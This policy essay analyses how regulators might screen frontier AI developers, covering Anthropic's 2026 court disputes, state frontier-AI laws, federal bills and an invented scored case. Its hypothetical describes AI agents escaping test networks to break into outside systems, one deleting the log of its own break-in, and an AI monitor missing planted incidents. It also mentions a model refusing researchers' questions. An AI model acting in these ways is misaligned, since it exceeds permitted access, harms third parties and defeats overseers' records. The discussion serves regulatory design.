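Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reviewed the government's full record of its reasons, which *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) describes as "slim". The D.C. Circuit asked only whether the department's decision was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on two episodes. Researchers at one agency had asked Claude questions that it would not answer, and Anthropic had objected that an operation under consideration would breach its terms of use. The department feared that a refusal during fighting could lead to deaths.

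That fear is reasonable, and a buyer is entitled to prefer a supplier that accepts its terms. The evidence gives weaker support to a designation that also affects other companies' contracts. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical account by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after delivery. The firm wonders whether a cloud provider that threatened to cut off a customer for not paying would now also count as a supply chain risk.

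The department also skipped procedures that the statute requires before a designation. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the court called this harmless error, partly because Anthropic eventually got to respond and its answers changed nothing. The majority also cited urgency, since war with Iran began within days of the dispute. But a response is less likely to persuade an official who has already announced his decision, so its failure is poor evidence that an earlier one would have failed. The six-month phase-out is also hard to reconcile with a danger too urgent for a hearing, though the department could answer that it can't replace such a tool overnight.

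The courts' disagreement about motive is the hardest part to judge from outside. Anthropic's public statements and its refusal of the contract term came close together and concerned the same subject, so either could explain the government's reaction. The best evidence would be how the department treated a supplier that refused the same term without commenting publicly. If the department simply bought from someone else, that would suggest the speech mattered.

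Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear its case, and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant the request, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

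Drafters of a licensing law can learn from how much depended on a few words when two courts considered the same events. One statute covered an "adversary" and the other covered "any person". A licensing standard that required developers to be "reliable" or "cooperative" would let officials count a refusal to accept their terms as a defect of character. The standard should specify the conduct that matters, such as breaking a rule or misleading the regulator, and explicitly exclude public criticism and contract disputes.

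### The June export controls

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that said it did not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos, and the public lost access to them. According to *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, the controls followed a report from another company, which had found a way round Fable's safety guardrails and alerted officials who had not taken part in earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining why or what had changed.

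Sexton complains of unequal treatment because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities and faced no such order. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because his source is an article about which model writes better code, which is little evidence of how easily somebody can get round either model's guardrails. Officials also had a specific report about Fable, and he doesn't claim they had one about GPT-5.5. He rightly asks whether they would have reacted the same way if they had, but nobody outside the government can answer that.

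There is also some evidence that the administration was not restricting only Anthropic. Two weeks after the export controls, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that officials had cleared a broad release. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* interprets this as a sign that OpenAI had learned from Anthropic's treatment. The think tank is strongly critical of Trump but concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

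So the same facts fit a government that reacted quickly to a real danger and one that was harsher on a company it was already fighting in court. Secrecy makes it impossible to tell which. The framework for reviewing advanced models, which officials completed in August, also remains unpublished. This secrecy hurts the government as well as developers, since officials who acted in good faith can't show that they did.

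### Safeguards and what they cost

Publishing the criteria is the easiest protection against unfair screening, and it helps most when done before there is a case to decide. If officials had published a rule that they would restrict any model whose guardrails failed in a specified way, outsiders could have checked whether Fable's guardrails had failed that way. The drawbacks are that firms can do just enough to comply and that some criteria would show attackers what to try. A regulator can keep the test details secret while publishing the kind of failure that triggers action and how long a restriction will last.

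The regulator should give written reasons both when it imposes a restriction and when it lifts one. Written reasons take staff time, and they help the losing side challenge the decision in court, which is part of their purpose. Where the evidence is classified, the regulator can publish a summary and give the full version to a judge. Having to explain in writing why one firm was treated differently from its rival may also lead an official to notice that he has no good reason for the difference.

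An independent hearing officer matters most when the agency's leaders have already taken a public position. But using one takes longer, and the officer may know less about the technology than the agency's own staff. Each place to put the officer also has drawbacks. Sexton notes that a reviewer inside the Commerce Department would have easier access to classified information but would be exposed to White House interference, while private auditors paid by the AI companies might approve whatever the companies submit. Private auditors would be better suited to technical findings than to decisions about character, because a company shouldn't choose and pay the people who judge its character.

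Letting old violations expire protects people like Schware, whose worst conduct was more than a decade old. But it also discards information, because some firms keep committing violations. Gradually reducing the weight of old violations, as Texas does, is a reasonable compromise. Lies to the regulator could lose weight more slowly, but a permanent mark gives the firm no reason to improve.

A right of appeal does little to help an applicant that goes out of business before the appeal ends. Anthropic waited more than six months for the D.C. Circuit's decision. In April the court had declined to suspend the designation while the case was pending, weighing what it called "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the military's needs in wartime. That reasoning would be hard on a small firm with one product. The law can set a deadline for the appeal and let the applicant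 keep operating under extra inspection unless the regulator shows this would be dangerous.

Outcome audits can reveal unfairness that no single file would show. The regulator can publish its refusal rates by applicants' size, age and region, and investigate any large gaps. It can also have two officers decide the same files independently. Suppose each reviews 200 files and refuses 20, and they agree on 180. They agree on 90 per cent of the files, but each has refused 10 applicants whom the other would have licensed, so half of each officer's refusals depend on who reviewed the file.

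With only a handful of developers, there are too few decisions for such comparisons, and reviewers would recognise each company even with its name removed. The regulator can still invent cases, decide how it would respond to each, and file the answers with a court or an inspector general. When a real report arrives about one company's guardrails, an auditor can compare the regulator's response with the answers officials gave before they knew which company would be involved.

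## Screening developers of frontier AI

California, New York and Illinois, the three American states with broad frontier AI laws, require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but they don't license developers. New York comes closest to screening applicants, because from 1 January 2027 a large developer may not operate there until it has told the state who owns it.

### New York's ownership filing

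Section 1428 of New York's General Business Law, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), requires only "large" frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and pay a share of the office's costs. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which contains the section, defines these as companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Together with their affiliates, they must also have had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

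A private developer must list everyone who beneficially owns 5 per cent or more of it or has done so in the past five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is a listed company, the list need cover only owners of 50 per cent or more. Every developer must also give the names it trades under, its office addresses and three contacts. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the information changes materially.

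The list for private companies is good. Its threshold is low enough to have caught the hidden shareholders of WOKO, the Albany radio station, and it includes past owners. The rule for listed companies is much weaker, because few of them have a majority owner. A private developer that sold shares on the stock market might go from naming a dozen owners to naming none, although the same people still ran it. Securities law already makes most holders of more than 5 per cent of a listed company identify themselves, so the state could look them up, but it could also ask the developer for their names. It is unclear whether a founder whose special shares carry 60 per cent of the votes and 15 per cent of the profits counts as a majority owner, since the Act's definitions don't cover beneficial ownership.

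Because of the revenue threshold, the managers of a disgraced developer could leave, found a new company and train a frontier model without filing anything. The new company would have had no revenue in the previous calendar year, so it would fall below the threshold unless it was still an affiliate of the old one.

A developer does not have to name its directors or officers, or list its past violations. The office could change this without a new law, because it decides what information the statement must contain. The office may also impose further reporting requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. But section 1428 gives the office no ground for refusing a statement, so a developer that disclosed many violations would still comply with the section.

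The office can fine a developer $1,000 for each day that it fails to file or to correct false information, after notice and a hearing. WOKO hid its shareholders for about twelve years, which would bring a fine of about $4.4 million at that rate. For a company with the minimum revenue of $500 million a year, that is less than 0.1 per cent of its revenue over the same period. The attorney general can also seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the Act and $3 million for each later one, and a false ownership statement would probably qualify. The higher limit for later violations is the only provision that clearly counts a developer's record against it. According to Morrison Foerster, the limits were $10 million and $30 million before the legislature amended the Act.

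The Act also bars materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. This rule is milder than the one the Nuclear Regulatory Commission applied at North Anna, where the company's honest belief was no defence, but stricter than a ban on deliberate lies because it also covers careless falsehoods.

### What the states will learn about incidents

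A regulator that wanted to compile a developer's track record would start with incident reports. New York requires a report within 72 hours of a "critical safety incident", but defines the term narrowly. Loss of control of a model or theft of its weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The only other incidents that count are a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases the risk of such a catastrophe.

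If AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into a hospital's billing system and copied its files, New York would not require a report as long as nobody was hurt and the agents hadn't deceived their developer. Reports that developers do file will be exempt from the state's public records law, and the office's annual summary will be anonymous. The office could still compile each developer's history, and it may pass incident reports to other government bodies, but customers would not see them.

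California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), requires safety frameworks and transparency reports that match New York's. According to Morrison Foerster, it gives developers 15 days to report an incident and does not require an ownership filing. Unlike New York's law, it protects employees who report safety problems, and these employees are often the best source on what a company has hidden.

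Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, its main addition is a yearly audit of large developers by an independent third party. Developers must report critical incidents to the state's emergency agency and its attorney general within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if somebody's life is at risk (Illinois Senate Republicans, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). A series of audits could eventually show whether a company fixes the faults that auditors find, which New York's form leaves out.

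### Bills in Congress

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It copies New York's ownership list almost word for word, but with yearly renewal and a fine of $10,000 a day. To count as a large developer, a company must have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years and had revenue above $50 million. This test would cover newcomers earlier than New York's, but not a company that spent $2 billion before it had anything to sell.

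The bill defines a critical safety incident to include any "loss of control", with or without injury. It does not define "loss of control", so a developer could argue that agents that left a test network were never out of control because staff could have shut them down.

The bill would screen the auditors of AI developers but not the developers themselves. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess their safety measures. To get a licence, an auditor would have to prove its independence from the AI industry and submit its methods and its staff's qualifications. It would lose the licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. The government would therefore judge an auditor partly by its track record, while a developer with a terrible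 record would only have to keep its filings up to date.

This makes some sense, because a government can replace an auditor much more easily than it can replace a frontier developer. But an auditor sees only what its client shows it, and a developer that has misled one auditor is likely to mislead the next. The government would at least need to tell a new auditor what earlier auditors had found.

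Under the bill, the Commerce Department could suspend a model by emergency order if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the department would have to justify the order at a hearing if the developer asked for one. The test is about the model, and nothing in the summary makes a developer's history a ground for an order, though that history might influence how far officials believed the developer's assurances.

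The summary also describes a clause overriding state rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. An ownership list doesn't clearly fall into any of those categories, so New York's filing requirement might survive. The clause may also change. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws and might go ahead without Obernolte.

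Other federal proposals also concentrate on models. Senate negotiators were discussing a duty of care for developers and a power to block unsafe releases (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Anthropic has drafted a bill under which the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed a near-term risk of catastrophe. Under the bill, outside evaluators would also regularly review each developer and its models, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The frontier-safety bills in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) would variously require shutdown switches, require model testing or ban superintelligence. As the firm describes them, none would judge a developer by its past conduct.

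### "Reputation and willingness"

In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a research and advocacy group in Washington, published a model bill for legislators to adapt. The group's *Release* (2024) describes a new federal agency that would regulate AI systems that posed risks. Developers of "high-concern" systems would need separate permits for their hardware, for training, for holding a model's weights and for deployment. Officials would score each application partly on the applicant's "resources, abilities, reputation and willingness" to carry out its safety plans. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *RTFB* goes through the bill section by section.

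He objected that this meant a company could follow every rule and still not be entitled to a permit. Officials could refuse a company because they disliked it or it had annoyed them. He thought the factor could lead officials to refuse Elon Musk a permit or exclude newcomers, who have no reputation yet. Since then, the Anthropic disputes have made it easier to imagine officials acting on a grudge.

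But he conceded that the alternative also has serious drawbacks. If everyone who technically qualifies must get a permit, the rules have to be safe even when an applicant ignores their spirit and looks for loopholes. Rules that strict would also burden companies that would have behaved well anyway. If officials may ask whether a company is acting in bad faith, the rules can be lighter, but the public has to trust the officials. He said the bill's approach made him uncomfortable and required too much trust, but he did not claim to have a solution.

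How much power the factor gave officials would depend on its weight, which the bill left to the agency. Suppose that the technical plans were worth 90 points, reputation and willingness were worth 10, and the pass mark was 70. An applicant with at least 70 points for its plans would pass whatever officials thought of it, and one with fewer than 60 would fail. Officials' opinion would decide the result only for applicants in between. Many applicants could fall in that range, because safety plans are expensive and companies would probably aim for the pass mark.

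"Reputation" is the weaker part of the phrase because it refers to what other people think of a company, which favors established companies with good press offices. "Willingness" is close to what the South Texas licensing board meant by character, which was how likely a company is to use its competence. A better draft would drop reputation and require officials to base findings about willingness on documented conduct, such as late reports or unrepaired faults. Officials would still have to interpret the documents, but a rejected applicant would know which evidence to dispute.

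He also found a problem with the penalties. Knowingly making a false statement in an application would be a felony, and so would training a model after a refusal. But using or improving a frontier model without applying for a permit would be a misdemeanour, so a company that expected a refusal would risk less by never applying. The heaviest penalty should be for avoiding screening.

The Center published a successor, the Responsible AI Act, in April 2025. Its announcement said that independent auditors would have to certify a developer's safeguards as adequate before a federal office decided whether to grant a permit (Center for AI Policy, 2025). Neither the announcement nor the group's short introduction, *Model Legislation* (2025), mentions reputation. This suggests that the factor had become less important, though short summaries might omit it. The group's director, Jason Green-Lowe, argued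 that it was unreasonable to bet the world's future on every developer always being responsible. That is a good argument for requiring audits of everyone, but regulators should still consider evidence that a particular developer has been irresponsible.

### Charters and quarterly certificates

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, wants AI companies to hold federal charters, as national banks do. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that a company worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress, and a smaller one from a new federal authority. Charters would need reapproval every ten years. Boards would include a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. The proposal, which she released on 1 October, is a framework and not yet a bill.

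The account mentions no test of a company's past conduct, but a vote in Congress would let members consider anything they liked. The vote is the weakest part of the framework, because hundreds of legislators can't give one set of written reasons and a company that lost would have no findings to appeal. Congress could instead set the criteria and leave each decision to the authority, which could hold hearings.

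Executives would also sign safety and compliance certificates every quarter under penalty of perjury, or forty certificates between one approval and the next. Like other certificates, these would be useful only if they gave specifics, such as the date on which staff tested the emergency shutdown and how long it took.

### A developer with a record

Larkmoor, an invented private company, trains frontier models and earns $2 billion a year. It applies for a licence under an imaginary federal law that screens developers. The law defines character as the likelihood that a developer will follow the licence's safety rules and tell the regulator the truth, judged by its documented conduct over the past five years. Public criticism of the government and contract disputes don't count.

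The regulator first finds out who runs Larkmoor. New York's form would list the founder, who owns 22 per cent, a cloud-computing company with 18 per cent, an investment fund with 9 per cent, and a former owner of 7 per cent who sold his stake two years ago. It would omit two investment vehicles with the same manager, which own 4.9 per cent each and together own more than the fund. It would also omit the head of safety, the directors and the terms on which the cloud company supplies Larkmoor's computers. If Larkmoor can't train anything without that supplier, the supplier may be able to set deadlines that safety staff can't resist. The regulator therefore asks for the supply contract as well as the voting agreements.

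Larkmoor's record resembles the incidents that leading developers reported in 2026, in which AI agents got into outside computer systems. Crowell & Moring expects such breaches to push the new Congress to focus on cybersecurity. According to Baker Botts, none of the incidents that developers had disclosed by early November had caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. Screening that counted only catastrophes would therefore have missed all of them.

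Eleven months ago, Larkmoor was testing how well its agents could hack a practice network when the agents found a route to the internet and broke into three real software companies. One of the companies noticed before Larkmoor did. The imaginary law requires notice to the government within 72 hours, but Larkmoor took 16 days. Seven months ago, a testing partner left a practice network connected to the internet by mistake, and one of Larkmoor's agents got into a university's server. Larkmoor then searched two years of old test logs, although no rule required it to, and found another break-in that nobody had noticed. It told the victim and the regulator.

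Suppose the regulator is choosing between two point schedules. The harm schedule gives 20 points for each test that leads to a break-in, whoever was at fault, and 5 for late notice. The conduct schedule gives 20 points for a break-in through the developer's own safeguards and 10 for one through a partner's. The developer gets 80 per cent fewer points for a break-in if it found the break-in itself and disclosed it before anyone else knew. Late notice adds 20 points, or 40 if deliberate. Under both schedules, 30 points lead to extra scrutiny and 60 to a hearing on whether to refuse the licence.

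| Event | Harm schedule | Conduct schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in during Larkmoor's own test | 20 | 20 |
| Notice to the government 13 days late | 5 | 20 |
| Break-in after the partner's mistake | 20 | 10 |
| Old break-in, found and disclosed by Larkmoor | 20 | 4 |
| **Total** | **65** | **54** |
| **Result** | Hearing | Extra scrutiny |

The totals are close, but they are on different sides of the cut-off, and small changes to the rules can reverse either result.

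| Change | Harm schedule | Conduct schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Count each victim separately | 105, hearing | 94, hearing |
| Swap the rules on voluntary disclosure | 49, extra scrutiny | 70, hearing |
| Ignore the partner's mistake | 45, extra scrutiny | 44, extra scrutiny |
| Find that the late notice was deliberate | 65, hearing | 74, hearing |
| Ignore the late notice because no law required it at the time | 60, hearing | 34, extra scrutiny |

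The unit of counting affects the score most. Larkmoor's own test was one event with three victims, but hundreds of agents may have taken part. At 20 points an agent, 300 agents would give Larkmoor 6,000 points. Counting victims seems the best compromise, since it reflects the harm and doesn't depend on how a developer divides work among copies of its model. If a law fined developers "per violation" without defining the unit, lawyers would have to settle what counts as one violation.

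The treatment of voluntary disclosure has the most effect on how companies behave. Under the harm schedule, Larkmoor would have scored 45 if it had never searched its old logs, so disclosing what it found moved it from extra scrutiny to a hearing. Under the conduct schedule, the search brings a 4-point penalty and doesn't change the outcome. But a purely selfish company might still not search. If there is a 2 per cent chance that anyone else will find an old break-in, the expected penalty for silence is 0.4 points. The regulator could remove this incentive by waiving the 4-point penalty, or by making the penalty for a hidden break-in that comes to light more than ten times as large.

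The discount for a partner's mistake is harder to defend. Larkmoor chose the partner and supplied the agent, and could have checked the network before the test began. If a partner's mistake counts for half as many points, developers will have a reason to send their riskiest tests to contractors. The regulator should give full points for the break-in and consider separately whether Larkmoor had checked the partner's work.

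Neither schedule accounts for how many tests a developer ran. Larkmoor ran 60,000 agent tests in the period, and three led to a break-in, or one in every 20,000. Its invented rival Pellow ran 2,000 tests and reported no break-ins. Even if Pellow's tests led to break-ins at the same rate as Larkmoor's, it would have had about a 90 per cent chance of a clean record. Pellow also deletes its test logs after thirty days, so it couldn't have checked for older break-ins. Requiring every developer to keep its logs would do more to make records comparable than refining the points.

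### Signing, watching and deciding

Larkmoor's head of safety then has to sign a statement. She can swear that on 1 March her staff checked all fourteen test networks in use, including three that partners run, and found no route to the internet from thirteen of them. She lists the fourteenth as an exception. She can't honestly swear that no agent will leave a test network, and "our tests are secure" is too vague to mean much.

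She also has to describe her inquiry, which is difficult because her staff can't read the logs of all 60,000 tests. Larkmoor uses another AI model to search them for suspicious behaviour. The regulator should make her state what share of the logs people read, and how often the monitoring model caught break-ins that staff had planted. If it caught 46 of 50, it missed about one in twelve of them, and she can swear to that without claiming to know what is in every log.

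Larkmoor is due for extra scrutiny under the conduct schedule, so inspectors will approve each practice network before a hacking test and attend some tests unannounced. In other industries, a firm could return to normal scrutiny after several clean inspections in a row. That works less well here because a network that contained last year's model may not contain a more capable one. Larkmoor should stay under extra scrutiny until it has completed the tests of two successive models without an escape. Basic containment checks should apply to every developer, including Pellow, because escalating scrutiny comes too late to prevent a first catastrophe.

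The regulator grants Larkmoor a two-year licence with conditions. Larkmoor's staff must verify a partner's network themselves, and the company must keep test logs for five years. An officer on call must be able to notify the government without waiting for the lawyers, which Larkmoor gives as the reason for its 16-day delay. The next model must stay inside the company until it passes a containment test. Refusing the licence would be excessive because Larkmoor disclosed more than it had to, and the threat of refusal would not be very credible when so few companies could replace it.

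Suppose an inspector then finds a message from the finance chief asking colleagues to hold back the notice until a share sale closed. Larkmoor's score rises to 74 and Larkmoor gets a hearing, but the score matters less than the lie about the lawyers. The regulator should find out who knew, bar those people from any role in safety or government filings, and appoint an outside monitor who reports directly to the regulator. If the directors approved the delay, the regulator should start looking for someone to take over the models.

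There are too few developers for the regulator to test statistically whether its scoring schedule predicts anything, but it can check its own consistency by scoring invented records before it opens Larkmoor's file.

### Where older rules fit badly

Licensing systems usually compare an applicant with many others. FINRA, which oversees brokers, sets its thresholds by comparing firms of similar size. If only five developers are compared, one will always rank last, even if all five are excellent. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that the number of models above the 10²⁶ threshold will grow from a handful today to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. However, one company may train dozens of these models, so a regulator could have many models to test and still have few developers to compare.

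If nearly every leading developer has had an incident, a past incident doesn't distinguish careful companies from careless ones. Grading developers against each other would excuse a failure that the whole industry shares, so the regulator should use fixed standards. It should look at details that vary between companies, such as how long an escape lasted before anyone noticed, whether the developer or the victim noticed first, and whether agents escaped twice by the same route. An escape by a known route is the strongest evidence against a developer, because the developer had been warned and had a chance to act.

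Developers can also fairly say that nobody had told them what was required. In the RKO case, the appeals court thought it unfair to disqualify a broadcaster for deals that weren't clearly improper when it made them. The same reasoning applies to a developer that connected a practice network to the internet before any rule prohibited it. A fair law would set a date and, for incidents before it, consider only how the developer responded. The excuse weakens with time, because after the disclosures of 2026 no developer can claim not to know that an agent might leave a test. Regulators will also find few convictions to rely on, because computer-crime laws usually require that a person intended the intrusion, and in these incidents there may be no such person.

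The hardest difference to deal with is that character in licensing law concerns people's intentions, but an agent can break into a company without anyone at the developer having wanted it. It is often right to treat the agent as a faulty machine and the break-in as a question of competence, as the South Texas board treated much of the bad construction work. But machines don't usually hide their faults, and the states' definitions of a critical incident already include models that deceive their developers. A developer also chooses how to train its model and usually has test results showing what the model tends to do. If those results showed that agents often ignored limits on their access, and managers went ahead with weak containment to save a month, that decision is evidence about the managers' character even though they never wanted a break-in.

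Harm done by an agent should count for the same number of points whether or not anyone instructed the agent to do it. Otherwise, a developer could improve its record by giving agents vaguer orders. The lack of an instruction should matter when the regulator decides whether anyone lied. Suppose an agent deletes the log of its own break-in, and Larkmoor's head of safety, unaware of this, signs a sworn statement that the log is complete. Her statement is false, but nobody at the company has deceived the regulator. A modest penalty on the company, as for the honest mistakes at North Anna, would give it a reason to store logs where agents can't change them. She should face a personal penalty only if she knew that agents could edit the logs and signed anyway.
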